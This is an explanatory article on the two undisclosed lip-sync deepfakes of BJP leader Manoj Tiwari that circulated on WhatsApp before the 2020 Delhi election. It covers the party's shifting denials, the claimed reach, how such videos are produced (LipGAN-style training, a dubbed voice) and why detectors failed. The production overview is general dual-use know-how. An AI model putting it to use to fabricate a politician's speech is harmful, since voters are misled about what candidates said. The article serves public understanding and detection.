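# The BJP's Deepfake Videos of Manoj Tiwari in the 2020 Delhi Election

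## The 2020 Delhi election and the two videos

Two short videos of the politician Manoj Tiwari circulated on WhatsApp in February 2020, in the last two days before Delhi's legislative assembly election. Tiwari led the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's national ruling party. He appeared to attack the city's government and ask for votes, speaking Haryanvi, a speech variety close to Hindi, in one video and English in the other. He had recorded neither appeal. A communications firm, The Ideaz Factory, had taken an older clip of him speaking Hindi on a different subject, replaced his voice with an imitator's and altered his mouth movements to match. *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election Campaign* (2020), by the journalist Nilesh Christopher, revealed this in Vice on 18 February, ten days after the vote, and the case became known as the first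 such use.

### The contest and the people

Delhi elects its own 70-member assembly. In 2020 the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) governed the territory under Chief Minister Arvind Kejriwal, having won 67 seats to the BJP's three at the previous election in 2015. The BJP governed India under Prime Minister Narendra Modi but was a very small opposition in Delhi. On 8 February the AAP won 62 seats and the BJP 8, on a turnout of about 63 per cent of 14.8 million registered voters. The result does not show whether the videos worked, because opinion polls had put the AAP far ahead a month earlier and a seat count cannot isolate the effect of two WhatsApp clips. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn nevertheless took the result as proof that the videos had failed.

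Tiwari was the BJP's president in Delhi but was not standing for a seat in the election. (Vice's opening line mistakenly calls him president of the whole party.) He had represented North East Delhi in the national parliament since 2014. Before politics he was a singer and actor, one of the biggest stars of films in Bhojpuri, a language of eastern Uttar Pradesh and western Bihar. People from that region, known in Delhi as Purvanchalis, make up most of the city's migrant population, according to The Week's *Number games* (2020). Outlook India wrote that the BJP used Tiwari to woo them.

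Neelkant Bakshi and Sagar Vishnoi did most of the talking about the videos afterwards. Bakshi was joint head of social media and IT for the Delhi BJP. Indians call such a unit an IT cell, and it runs a party's social media and messaging campaigns. Vishnoi was chief strategist at The Ideaz Factory, a firm that worked from Chandigarh, north of Delhi. Vice reported that the IT cell and the firm had made the videos in partnership, but the party began to disown that account within a day.

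WhatsApp suits this sort of campaigning because a party worker can post a clip to one group and its members can forward it to others. The service encrypts messages, so newspapers, rival parties and regulators can't watch the clip spread. Bakshi told ThePrint, in *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried*, that the Delhi BJP knew of 5,800 groups to which it could send a video. Vice reported that more than 30 deaths in India in 2018 had been linked to WhatsApp rumours.

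### What the videos showed

Each video lasts 44 seconds and shows Tiwari sitting in front of a green wall and talking to the camera, with the same expressions and gestures in both. The Quint's *Delhi Polls* has the fullest version of the script. In it, the speaker asks whether the 500 new schools Kejriwal promised have started, and whether he has installed the 15 lakh (1.5 million) CCTV cameras he promised. "He just cheated us on the basis of such promises," the speaker says. He adds that Delhi now has a chance to change all that, and urges viewers to "press the lotus button on 8 February" to bring in a government led by Modi. The lotus is the BJP's symbol on the voting machine. Modi was prime minister and not a candidate in Delhi.

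The videos carried no disclosure, meaning a label or statement telling viewers that footage is synthetic or altered. ThePrint found both "quite convincing".

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with deep learning (software that learns patterns from large numbers of examples) so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. The word blends "deep learning" and "fake", according to Chowdhury (2020) in *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. ThePrint traces it to a Reddit user who posted altered videos under that name in 2017. Many of the best-known examples are face swaps, which put one person's face on another person's body. The Tiwari videos are lip-sync deepfakes, which are less conspicuous. The maker keeps real footage and changes only the mouth region to fit a new soundtrack. Because the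 background, the hands and most of the face are genuine, even a suspicious viewer has few signs of alteration to notice.

A cheapfake is a misleading video or image made with ordinary editing, without deep learning. India had many cheapfakes before 2020, and Chowdhury worried that deepfakes would add to an unsolved problem.

Vishnoi disliked the word "deepfake" for his firm's work. In The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake*, he reserved the word for content made with ill intent, but granted that "the technicalities are the same". Deepfakes are usually defined by technique rather than intent, so the videos qualify if the firm used the method it described to Vice.

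### What Tiwari had really been saying

In the original clip, Tiwari spoke about the Citizenship Amendment Bill, not schools or cameras. In The Quint's translation, he congratulates everyone because the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, has passed the bill. He says Modi's government has done justice to Hindus, Sikhs, Jains, Buddhists, Parsis and Christians who suffered atrocities in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan and came to India, and that they will now become citizens. ThePrint also identifies the source as a video Tiwari released in support of the law after Parliament passed it in December 2019, and Outlook India calls it an old message about the law. Deccan Herald, drawing on Vice and the Hindustan Times, adds that he spoke about Kejriwal's opposition to the law.

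So the firm did not translate a speech. It put a new speech into an old picture.

Many accounts miss that the original video had a different message. MIT, in an online series on deepfakes, describes the original as a 44-second Hindi monologue promoting the BJP and criticising Kejriwal's government, which would make the altered videos translations of it. New Lines Magazine calls them AI-generated "dubs", which suggests the same. Dawn made a different mistake, reporting that only the Haryanvi video was fake and so implying that Tiwari had really given the speech in English. Vice may have caused some of the confusion, because it embedded the original clip but did not describe what Tiwari said. Readers who skipped the clip or did not know Hindi could easily assume that the message was the same.

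The difference changes what viewers got wrong. If Tiwari had recorded the appeal in Hindi and the firm had translated it into Haryanvi, viewers would have overestimated his Haryanvi, but they would have been right that he had accused Kejriwal of cheating the voters. Anyone with both recordings could have checked one against the other. In the actual source footage, Tiwari was praising a national law and made no such accusation. Viewers saw a party leader make specific charges against a named opponent on the eve of a vote, although he had not made them in that footage.

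This also refutes part of Vishnoi's defence. He told The Logical Indian that the video carried the message the party had been spreading anyway, and that "there was nothing fake apart from his voice." The first claim may well be right, since Vice reported that the BJP had scripted, vetted and approved the speech. The second is wrong because the words were new too. Even if the party approved the script, the videos fabricated Tiwari's delivery of it.

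### Who the Haryanvi video was for

According to Vice, the English video was for "urban Delhi voters", and the Haryanvi one was meant to turn the city's "large Haryanvi-speaking migrant worker population" against the AAP. Outlook India narrowed this to migrant workers from Haryana, the state that surrounds Delhi on three sides. Neither description fits the available figures well.

Most migrants to Delhi come from states other than Haryana, chiefly Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. The Lok Sabha's *Survey on Migration Rate to Delhi by NCRPB* (2009), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives census figures for the 2.2 million people who moved to the city between 1991 and 2001. Of these, 40 per cent came from Uttar Pradesh, 19 per cent from Bihar, and under 8 per cent, or about 175,000 people, from Haryana. Swaniti cites a 2013 survey for the Delhi government that put Uttar Pradesh at 47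 per cent of migrants and Bihar at 31 per cent, which leaves 22 per cent for Haryana and all other states combined.

Language figures are harder to read, because the census files Haryanvi under Hindi as one of its many mother tongues. Delhi had 14.3 million people in that Hindi group in 2011, according to the Census of India's *Growth of Scheduled Languages*. A rough ceiling for the Haryanvi speakers among them follows from three other numbers:

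- The census's *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues* puts Haryanvi speakers in the whole of India at 9.8 million.
- Haryana had 22.3 million people in the Hindi group.
- Of those, 42 per cent gave Haryanvi as their mother tongue, by The Hindu's breakdown of the same census. That makes about 9.4 million.

Subtracting leaves roughly 430,000 declared Haryanvi speakers in all of India outside Haryana (between 300,000 and 550,000, allowing for rounding in the 42 per cent). If all of them had lived in Delhi, they would have made up at most about 4 per cent of the city's Hindi group. In North West Delhi district, which borders Haryana, only 1.1 per cent of residents named Haryanvi as their first language.

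These counts are probably too low. Even in Haryana, more than half of the Hindi group called their mother tongue simply Hindi. Puneet Singh Singhal, who runs an archive of Delhi's village life, gave one reason in an opinion piece for The Quint: parents in his South Delhi village treated Haryanvi as a burden and pushed their children towards standard Hindi and English. He also points out that Haryanvi is native to the part of Delhi west of the river Yamuna, so its speakers there are not necessarily migrants. A colonial survey published in 1916 recorded 236,000 speakers in Delhi district.

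Delhi therefore has Haryanvi-speaking voters, perhaps many more than the census shows, but a good number of them belong to families that never migrated. The typical migrant worker came from Uttar Pradesh or Bihar, and Tiwari could already address the Bhojpuri speakers among them in their own language. The figures suggest that the Haryanvi video was probably aimed at the villages of outer Delhi and at settled families from Haryana, for whom a Bhojpuri film star was an outsider. Bakshi told Vice only that the videos let the party "convincingly approach the target audience" in a language its leader did not speak. Haryanvi is close to Hindi, so most of that audience could presumably have followed Tiwari's ordinary Hindi, and the video would have done more to make him seem familiar than to help them understand him.

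### From the source clip to the party's denials

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | Tiwari releases his Hindi message on the citizenship law. |
| 6 February 2020 | The Delhi BJP sends the Haryanvi video to its WhatsApp groups, by Bakshi's account to ThePrint. |
| 7 February | Both videos are circulating on WhatsApp, according to Vice. |
| 8 February | Delhi votes. |
| 11 February | Officials count the votes. |
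| 18 February | Vice publishes its report, with Bakshi praising the technology. |
| 19 February | Bakshi states that the videos were a pilot and that the party had no tie-up with any agency. |
| 20 February | Chowdhury reports that Bakshi has told the broadcaster NDTV he does not intend to use deepfakes in future Delhi elections. |
| 21 February | Bakshi tells ThePrint that the Delhi BJP was a "victim of this technology". |

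The Quint, BOOM and The Logical Indian all repeat Vice's date of 7 February for the first circulation. Bakshi gives 6 February, but the two dates may be compatible. He and Vice agree that the Haryanvi video came first and that the party followed it with an English one after seeing the response, so the Haryanvi video may have gone out on the 6th and the English one on the 7th. In that case, the firm needed only about a day to make the second video. On either date, opponents and fact-checkers had at most two days to notice the videos and warn voters. Vice reported that a few members of the WhatsApp groups remarked on an odd movement of the mouth, but ThePrint credits Vice's 18 February article with first reporting that the videos were deepfakes.

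### Other manipulated material in the campaign

An altered video of Tiwari had already appeared that winter. On 11 January the AAP posted a clip on Twitter that combined scenes from his Bhojpuri music albums and replaced the soundtrack, so that he seemed to dance to the party's campaign song, "Lage Raho Kejriwal". The BJP complained to the Election Commission, which runs and polices Indian elections, and sent the AAP a defamation notice for 500 crore (5 billion) rupees, according to The Free Press Journal's *‘Who gave AAP the right’* (2020). "Who gave AAP the right to use my videos," Tiwari asked. When election officials demanded an explanation, the AAP replied that a supporter, not a party member, had made the clip, The Pioneer reported. A month later the BJP would also point to an outsider. The clip required only ordinary editing, and it worked more as mockery than deception, since few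 viewers can have believed that Tiwari was dancing for his opponents.

A cruder forgery, which was meant to be believed, also spread on Facebook and Twitter. It was a screenshot of a message in which Tiwari supposedly admitted that the BJP was losing Delhi and blamed colleagues for working against him. People sharing it claimed that he had posted the message on 7 February and then deleted it. Alphonso (2020), in *False*, a fact check for BOOM, found no replies to any such message and no archived copy. He then used an app called Fake Tweeter to make his own false message under Tiwari's name, and the app added the same profile pictures of people "liking" it as in the viral screenshot. BOOM published the fact check on 10 February. The deepfakes had circulated at the same time, but nobody reported on them for another eight days.

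The BJP's side also misrepresented real footage. Around 31 January, Amit Malviya, who headed the party's national IT cell, shared a video of a beating in a crowd around an open car. According to The Quint, he alleged that AAP workers were lynching a man while Kejriwal looked on. BOOM found that the video was old and its caption misleading.

While researching the Tiwari videos, ThePrint found another deepfake, of Kejriwal speaking Punjabi. ThePrint did not report who made it or when, so it is unclear whether the video was part of this campaign.

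## What the party and the firm said about the videos' origin and reach

The maker of the Tiwari videos is known, unlike that of the Kejriwal video, but it is less clear who ordered them. Nearly all the evidence comes from two men with something to gain or lose. Neelkant Bakshi helped run social media for the Delhi BJP, and Sagar Vishnoi's firm sold campaign services. Both spoke to Vice with some pride but became guarded once the story drew criticism, and Bakshi's account changed repeatedly between 18 and 21 February. None of the news reports from those days cites a contract, an invoice or a message between the party and the firm.

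### Bakshi's four days of statements

In Vice's article of 18 February, Bakshi said, "Deepfake technology has helped us scale campaign efforts like never before," and called the response encouraging. None of his quotes in the article suggest that the videos had come from a stranger.

He issued a statement the next day. According to ThePrint, he still held that the technology "definitely sounds good" if people use it positively, but he now described the videos as a pilot and said they had played no part in real campaigning. He also denied that the party had "tied up with any agency" to make them. By his account, a team member "had come across" a video of Tiwari speaking Haryanvi, which the party sent to its internal groups and people it knew for feedback. Some thought English would have been better, so a team member asked for an English video, "which those guys gave us." ThePrint identifies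 "those guys" as The Ideaz Factory.

The speech may have been a "pilot" in terms of what the party hoped to learn, but it was also an election appeal. Viewers heard a call to press the lotus button on 8 February, and according to Bakshi, the party sent the speech out on the 6th.

Bakshi went further in NDTV's *BJP Shared Deepfake Video On WhatsApp During Delhi Campaign* (20 February 2020). The BJP told NDTV that it had neither hired nor paid the firm. "We have no contract with the company," Bakshi said, adding that he did not know which company it was and had never met its people. But he also said he got the English version after he "requested the volunteer to speak to the company" so that the party could see whether the lip-syncing was convincing. The volunteer, who acted as a go-between and could get a second video from the firm before polling day, had a working connection with it even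 if Bakshi did not.

The same day, Chowdhury reported that Bakshi had told NDTV he did not intend to use deepfakes in future Delhi elections. NDTV's written article doesn't include the remark, so he may have made it on air. The remark implies that using deepfakes had been his unit's choice, rather than something done without its involvement.

By 21 February he was telling ThePrint that the Delhi BJP was a "victim of this technology". He said someone had taken a Facebook video of Tiwari and sent the party a version with changed content in Haryanvi. He called this "shocking for us" because the opposition, especially the AAP, might have used such a thing in bad taste. He condemned the technology and said it had been used "without our consent." The Logical Indian quotes almost the same words from a Mojo Story video report, so a slip of the tongue is unlikely.

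This last version does not fit the earlier ones. A day before, NDTV had quoted Bakshi as saying of the reaction to the Haryanvi video, "It's great, people liked it." If the party had been shocked by a forgery of its own leader, it is unlikely that it would have sent the video to thousands of groups without a warning and then asked for another in English.

Khemchand Sharma, a member of the BJP's national IT and social media campaign committee, seemed to contradict Bakshi's denial that an outside agency had been working for the campaign. When ThePrint asked him about the deepfakes, Sharma said that "third-party agencies have made a mess this time" and that better handling of communications could have brought the party a better result in Delhi. But he named no firm and referred to agencies in the plural, and he may have been complaining about the whole Delhi effort.

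### What the firm said, and stopped saying

Vishnoi told Vice on the record how the firm made the videos, and spoke of having "debuted" the tool for campaigning. The firm planned to take the idea to the coming elections in Bihar and the United States, so it had strong reason to present the Delhi work as a success backed by a major party.

Nilesh Christopher, the Vice reporter, told NDTV more about those early conversations. He had contacted the firm, which sent him the video. "Initially, the company said they have an arrangement with the BJP," he recalled, and the firm described the work as a trial of two videos meant to reach Haryanvi speakers. Later it would not comment. His recollection supports Bakshi on one point, that this was some kind of trial. It sits less well with Bakshi's story that the English video was an afterthought, though a remark recalled in paraphrase is thin evidence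 about what anyone had planned. (An English video would also have been a strange way to reach Haryanvi speakers.)

After the story broke, the firm told NDTV that it could not comment "because of client-agency relationship". Vishnoi declined to speak to ThePrint, and told The Logical Indian that "after the media's outburst" the firm could not disclose how and when the production happened, or "how we were approached". The remarks to NDTV and The Logical Indian suggest that a client approached the firm, rather than the firm making the clip on its own initiative and sending it to the party. The firm did not name the client in either statement. It could have been the Delhi BJP itself, the volunteer Bakshi mentioned, or some other intermediary.

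Vishnoi conceded to The Logical Indian that the video should have gone out with a disclaimer saying that the voice was dubbed. He did not say whether the firm had proposed one to whoever received the file.

### Commission, payment and consent

The Delhi BJP circulated the Haryanvi video, and someone on its side then asked the firm for the English one. Both facts stayed the same in every version of the story. Bakshi repeated them while trying to distance the party from the technology. These admissions deserve more trust than his praise on 18 February or his condemnation on 21 February, because they did not help him.

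A deepfake of a politician is authorised if it was made with the approval of that politician or their party. The English video was authorised because the party's own people requested it, whether or not anyone was paid. The claim to have been a victim can therefore apply, at most, to the Haryanvi video.

The origin of that first video is still disputed. Vice wrote that the IT cell had "partnered" with the firm and that the BJP had scripted, vetted and approved the speech. If that is right, the party commissioned the video in the ordinary sense. But Vice does not say who told it about the script, and the most likely sources are Bakshi and the firm, both of whom were then keen to be associated with the work. Bakshi's denials contradict Vice's account, but they all date from after the criticism began.

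A third possibility would reconcile most of the testimony. The firm, or a volunteer who knew it, may have made the Haryanvi video as a free sample to win later business. The party may then have liked the sample, circulated it and asked for another. In that case, Bakshi could truthfully say there was no contract or payment, while the firm could describe an "arrangement" and a trial, and consider the party a client. Small agencies sometimes win work this way, and the firm hoped to expand. But this explanation conflicts with Vice's statement that the party wrote and approved the script, unless the volunteer did so on the party's behalf. It is also inconsistent with Bakshi's shock.

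The party probably knew about the Haryanvi video before it was finished. The firm's first account, its later references to a client and Vice's report all support this, and only Bakshi's later statements suggest otherwise. The evidence that the party paid for it is weaker. Bakshi denied it outright, the firm never said publicly that it had sent a bill, and an agency might well do a trial for free.

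There is almost no evidence about whether Tiwari himself consented. Vice, NDTV, BOOM, ThePrint and The Logical Indian all quote Bakshi, but none quotes Tiwari on the deepfakes. When Bakshi said "without our consent", he was speaking for the party. Making the videos did not require Tiwari's cooperation, because the source clip was already public and an imitator supplied the voice.

Tiwari's silence about the deepfakes contrasts with his response in January, when he publicly demanded to know what right the AAP had to use his music videos. He may not have minded the deepfakes, or he may have preferred, as state party president, to deal with his own IT cell in private, but his silence is weak evidence for either explanation.

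Some later accounts said who had made or released the videos. In an interview carried by the Florida station WJCT, the American broadcaster NPR said that Tiwari himself had "released" both videos, but gave no source for his involvement. Del Castillo (2020), in *Un candidato que intenta captar votos en una lengua que no habla*, an article for the Spanish news site elDiario.es, credited the BJP's own technicians with making the English video. He also called the case the first in which a party acknowledged deepfakes as part of its official campaign. That fairly summarised what Bakshi had told Vice, but by the time the article appeared on 22 February, Bakshi had spent three days taking it back.

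### 5,800 groups and 15 million people

Vice, citing Bakshi, reported that the party distributed the deepfakes to 5,800 WhatsApp groups in Delhi and the National Capital Region (NCR), which includes surrounding districts of neighbouring states, and that the videos reached about 15 million people. Later accounts repeat both figures together, but one is better supported than the other.

Bakshi repeated the number of groups to NDTV and ThePrint. By then he was calling the circulation "internal", and a smaller number would have suited him better, which is some reason to believe him. No outsider has checked the number, and it could be the size of the party's whole network rather than a count of the groups that received each video.

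The 15 million figure rests on Vice's paraphrase. In the words that NDTV and ThePrint quote, Bakshi counts only groups, not people. Others repeated the larger number with varying care. Del Castillo gave it as the party's own calculation, and MIT wrote that the videos "reportedly reached" that many. The Hindu wrote that the videos were "sent to 15 million voters", which changes the claim by implying that the party sent them to people who were reached through forwarding, and by counting as voters people in the NCR outside Delhi, who had no vote in this election.

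A simple multiplication shows how large the claim is. The arithmetic here is the author's own and not a published estimate. In 2020 a WhatsApp group could hold at most 256 members. If all 5,800 groups were full and nobody belonged to two of them, the party could have reached

5,800 × 256 = 1,484,800 people.

Reaching 15 million people through those groups alone would have required about 2,586 members in each, ten times the limit. Delhi itself had fewer than 15 million registered voters, but the NCR has a much larger population, so the total is not impossible. Most viewers, however, would have had to receive the videos through forwarding.

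The real figure must have been well below even this maximum of 1.48 million. Few groups are full, and party workers tend to belong to several at once, such as one for the neighbourhood, one for the district and one for volunteers. If the groups averaged 150 members and each person belonged to three, the direct audience would have been 290,000. Both averages are guesses, meant only to show how much the total shrinks under ordinary conditions.

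Forwarding could have added a great deal. At the time, WhatsApp let a user forward a message to five chats at once, and each chat could be a group. The user could then repeat the step with five more. (The company's tighter rule, one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through many hands, came in April 2020.) The number of people who would have had to forward the video depends on what one assumes about the groups:

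- **Every group full, with no overlap.** One person forwarding once to five groups reaches 5 × 255 = 1,275 new people. The missing 13.5 million would take about 10,600 such people, or one in 140 of the direct audience.
- **Smaller groups.** Suppose the party's groups averaged 100 members, giving 580,000 direct recipients, and each forward to five groups found 50 new people in each. The missing 14.4 million would then take about 57,700 people, or one in ten of the direct audience.

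Later recipients could also forward the video, so fewer forwards would have been needed from the first audience. But overlap would have increasingly slowed its spread, as more of each new group would already have seen it. The party also had only two days before the vote. Forwarding could in principle have carried the videos to 15 million people, but that would have made them one of the most widely seen items of the campaign. Such a reach is hard to reconcile with the fact that no news outlet reported anything wrong with them for ten days, although a convincing fake may pass without comment.

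Bakshi could not have known how many people saw the videos. WhatsApp shows a sender which members of a group have received and opened a message, but not how many people see it after someone else forwards it. A party could add up the numbers for its own groups, but any figure for the wider audience was a guess.

The published figure of 15 million may come from a confusion of units. Indians commonly count in lakhs, or hundreds of thousands, and 5,800 groups of 256 members would hold 1,484,800 people, almost exactly 15 lakh. Somebody may have rounded the total to "15 lakh", and "lakh" may then have become "million". No source reports such a slip, so this is conjecture, but it would explain why the claim is ten times what the groups could hold. Even 15 lakh would be a theoretical maximum, not a count of people who saw the videos.

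### Did the videos move any votes?

Bakshi's evidence that the videos worked consists of compliments from viewers. He told Vice that housewives in one group had found it heartening "to watch our leader speak my language", and he told NDTV that many people had called the videos interesting, especially the Haryanvi one. He chose these reactions himself, from groups that his party had assembled, and they leave out people who disliked the video, ignored it or muted the group. The woman who said "our leader" was presumably already going to vote for the BJP, and nobody asked the people who praised the videos whether they had changed their minds.

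Bakshi gave reporters conflicting accounts of the videos' circulation. He claimed to some that they had a vast persuasive reach, but told NDTV that they were a private trial with "internal" circulation. If the NDTV account is true, the case that the videos affected votes is even weaker, since most direct viewers would have been supporters.

The BJP's defeat is also a poor measure of the videos' effect. The party lost heavily but won five more seats than in the previous election, so one could cite the result to argue that the videos failed or that they helped.

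Measuring an effect requires comparing similar people who did and did not see the video. Del Castillo describes an experiment of roughly this kind, which two researchers at Loughborough University in Britain published in the same week as Vice's report. They showed a representative sample of 2,005 Britons different cuts of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. One group saw the full version, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals the trick. The others saw only a 4- or 26-second clip of the fake Obama insulting Donald Trump. Of those who did not see the reveal, about 15.5 per cent were deceived, roughly 35 per cent were unsure, and 48 per cent said confidently that someone had manipulated the video.

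Those percentages do not apply to Delhi. The researchers thought Obama's insult highly improbable, which should have helped viewers doubt it, whereas viewers would expect a BJP leader to ask people to vote BJP. The experiment also measured belief rather than how people meant to vote. Measuring that in Delhi would have required showing the Tiwari video to some voters chosen at random, withholding it from others, and asking both groups about their voting intentions. No such study is known, and it would be very hard to reconstruct one now because neither the party nor WhatsApp has published any record of who watched the videos.

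## How the videos were made and what examiners found

Sagar Vishnoi briefly described the production to Vice. The Ideaz Factory hired a dubbing artist, who read the Haryanvi script while imitating Tiwari. The firm then used "a 'lip-sync' deepfake algorithm", which it had trained on Tiwari's speeches "to translate audio sounds into basic mouth shapes", and laid the new speech over the old clip. Vishnoi did not name the software, and the firm refused to tell Vice more about it. Researchers had published several methods of this kind by 2020, and their papers describe most of the steps he left out.

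### From the imitator's voice to Tiwari's mouth

A lip-sync production like the one Vishnoi described goes roughly as follows:

1. The maker keeps the picture from a real clip and drops its sound.
2. A performer records the new script.
3. For each frame of the picture, software takes a short stretch of the recording and works out what shape the mouth should have at that moment.
4. The software draws that mouth on the speaker's own face, at the angle of his head in that frame.
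5. The maker blends the new mouth into the frame and joins the finished frames to the performer's recording.

Video often runs at about 25 frames a second. If Tiwari's clip did, each 44-second video needed about 1,100 mouth images, one per frame, and the pair needed about 2,200.

Both versions used the same old frames for everything outside the mouth region, so Tiwari moves his head and hands identically in Haryanvi and in English. The new speech therefore had to fit the old gestures. A translated speech is usually longer or shorter than the original, but both videos last 44 seconds, so the firm presumably adjusted the script or the artist's pace to suit the footage.

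The voice was human because, as Vishnoi admitted to Vice, the firm's technology was not yet mature enough to synthesise one. Some later accounts get this wrong, including Outlook's *The Rise of AI Deception in Elections* (2024), which says the BJP used AI "to imitate Tiwari's voice". It also describes Vishnoi as the consultant who "debunked" the video, although his own firm had made it.

### How software learns to match lips to sound

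Kaur, Buhari and colleagues (2024), in *Hindi audio-video-Deepfake (HAV-DF)*, built a collection of Hindi deepfakes for testing detectors. They write lip-syncing as a chain of operations:

new frame = G( f( E_audio(sound), E_lip(old frame) ) )

The network E_audio turns the sound into a list of numbers, and E_lip does the same for the picture of the lips. The function f combines the two lists, and the generator G draws a new frame from the result.

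The generator first has to learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds. In October 2019, less than four months before the Delhi election, a team led from IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian computing institute, published a way to teach it. *Towards Automatic Face-to-Face Translation* (Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2019) describes a model called LipGAN, which the team trained on about 29 hours of footage of people talking. Such footage provides the right answers because it shows the mouth shape each speaker made for every sound.

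In each training exercise, the researchers took one frame and the 350 milliseconds of sound around it, and blanked out the lower half of the face. They gave the generator the blanked frame, the sound and another frame of the same person from a different moment. It had to fill in the missing half. They then measured its error:

error = (1/N) Σ ‖S − G(S′, A)‖₁

Here S is the real frame, S′ is the frame from another moment, A is the sound and N is the number of examples. The formula subtracts the generated frame from the real one, pixel by pixel, and adds up the differences regardless of sign, so a perfect copy scores zero.

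Generated speech can look wrong even when the error is low, because the lips fill only a small part of the picture and a slightly wrong mouth adds little to the total. The team therefore trained a second network, called a discriminator, to detect whether a face and a sound matched. Its examples included generated faces, real faces with their own sound, and real faces with sound from another moment. Without the mismatched real faces, the discriminator could have picked out the pictures that looked artificial without using the sound. Training the two networks against each other pushed the generator towards mouths that looked real and matched the sound.

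This training uses no words or transcripts, so Prajwal and colleagues could apply the model to Hindi and English alike. Training is the slow part, but a maker may need to do it only once. ThePrint reports that software processed footage for 56 hours to produce the fake of Barack Obama with Jordan Peele's voice. If the firm had already trained a model for the Haryanvi video, the English video may have needed little more than a new recording and another run of the model, which makes a turnaround of about a day believable.

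### Which tool the firm might have used

Saniat Sohrawardi, a deepfake researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, guessed that the firm had used vid2vid, a program from the chipmaker Nvidia. He told Vice that he was "judging by the timeline of their work", so his guess was not based on traces in the videos.

*Video-to-Video Synthesis* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the original paper on vid2vid, shows that the program could have done only part of the job. Vid2vid turns a sequence of simple images, such as line drawings of a face, into realistic video. It does not take sound as an input, so the firm would have needed another program to turn the dubbing artist's recording into moving outlines of a mouth. Vid2vid also generates the whole frame, including the background, whereas the firm claimed to have altered only the lips. The firm could have cut out the new mouth and pasted it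 into the original footage, but Vishnoi mentioned no such step.

Vice named Face2Face as the only other well-known algorithm for the task, but it fits his account even less well. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) describes filming an actor with a webcam and transferring his expressions to a person in an existing video. For each new expression, the software searched that person's footage for the best-matching mouth. The dubbing artist would therefore have had to perform on camera. His other facial movements would have carried over too, yet Tiwari's expressions are the same in both versions.

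*And I Approve of This Deepfake*, an item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, states that the firm transferred "the actor's mouth and jaw motions" onto Tiwari's face. That method resembles Face2Face and conflicts with Vishnoi's description of translating sounds. Vice is the only source the item names for the production, so its account is probably a misreading of Vice's report.

Neither of Vice's two candidate methods starts from sound. Prajwal and colleagues compare several that do, including a 2017 system that learned Obama's lip movements from audio. That system worked for one speaker, which would fit Vishnoi's remark about training on Tiwari's speeches. But they judged that it did not work for other languages, and the firm needed English as well as Haryanvi. LipGAN worked across faces and languages, and its code was public, but it did not need training on the target's speeches. Vishnoi's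 comments suggest that the firm used a model driven by sound, but it could have adapted either of these systems or used something else.

The Hyderabad work is also the closest published parallel to what the firm was trying to do. Jha, Voleti and colleagues, in *Cross-Language Speech Dependent Lip-Synchronization*, had already tackled the mismatch between dubbed speech and a speaker's lips. Prajwal and colleagues then built a full system that took a video of someone speaking English, translated the words, synthesised Hindi speech, made it sound like the speaker and changed the lips to match. They asked viewers to rate the overall experience from 1 to 5:

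| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Automatic dubbing with a converted voice | 2.54 |
| The same, with lip-sync | 2.96 |
| Human dubbing | 4.18 |
| Human dubbing, with lip-sync | 4.55 |

Viewers thus most liked the combination the firm used, a human voice with computer-generated lips. The ratings also suggest why a campaign would have avoided a synthetic voice in 2020. The Hyderabad team could imitate a voice from only about ten minutes of a speaker's audio, but the synthetic Hindi speech it started from scored 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for real speech. The team had to record its own Hindi training material because no large public collection existed.

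Accounts differ on how much skill the Tiwari videos required. Donara Barojan, a disinformation researcher, told ThePrint that their makers had used publicly available software that "doesn't require advanced IT skills". Vishnoi, who had a commercial reason to make the work sound rare, told The Logical Indian that free phone apps produced poor results and that a really believable video needed "an artist from the dark web". LipGAN's public release supports Barojan's claim that the software was available, although running such a model well still took some expertise.

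Copying a voice no longer requires an imitator. Kaur and colleagues estimate that cloning one takes a sample of between a few seconds and several minutes, and *Generative AI for Video Translation* (2025) proposes a system for translating video conferences between languages. By March 2026, BOOM's *Deepfake Tracker* listed 247 claims that the site had debunked, 89 of which involved AI voices.

### What the examiners could tell

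Vice shared the videos with the Rochester researchers, who believed that they were deepfakes but were still waiting for their detection software to confirm it. No result appears to have been published. Sohrawardi and his colleague Matthew Wright described their detector that October in Route Fifty's *In a Battle of AI Versus AI, Researchers Are Preparing* (2020), without mentioning Tiwari. The detector extracts data from the face in each frame and checks for inconsistencies between consecutive frames. That approach suits lip-sync deepfakes, because a model such as LipGAN generates each frame separately. But Sohrawardi and Wright warned that "even the best models do poorly on videos found online."

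They also described detectors that learn a famous person's habits, such as gestures and pauses, and check whether a video matches them. Such a detector would have had difficulty with the Tiwari videos because the gestures really were his. Only the speech, and how it fitted the gestures, could have shown that the videos were fake.

AltNews, an Indian fact-checking site, could not tell that the videos were fake when Vice asked it to check them, though the site had checked thousands of altered images and videos in three years. AltNews's founder, Pratik Sinha, said it was impossible to verify "something that you don't recognise is doctored."

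Barojan told ThePrint that "no one noticed it was a deepfake" before its creators said so. That is a little too strong, given the WhatsApp group members who had remarked on the mouth movement, though none of them is known to have worked out the cause or warned anyone publicly. Tarunima Prabhakar, co-founder of Tattle, a project that archives WhatsApp content, also called the lip movement "definitely a little odd" in an NPR interview carried by WLRN (2020), but she was speaking after Vice's report, when it was much easier to see what was wrong.

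Indian fact-checkers now have more detection tools to try. Vishvas News used one of them, the University at Buffalo's free *Deepfake-o-Meter*, on a video in December 2025, according to the service. But CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) reports that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. *Fit for Purpose?* tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that all of them struggled, especially with video. Language may add to the difficulty, since the detectors that Kaur and colleagues tried did worse on their Hindi collection than on two standard English-language ones.

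### What the source footage proves

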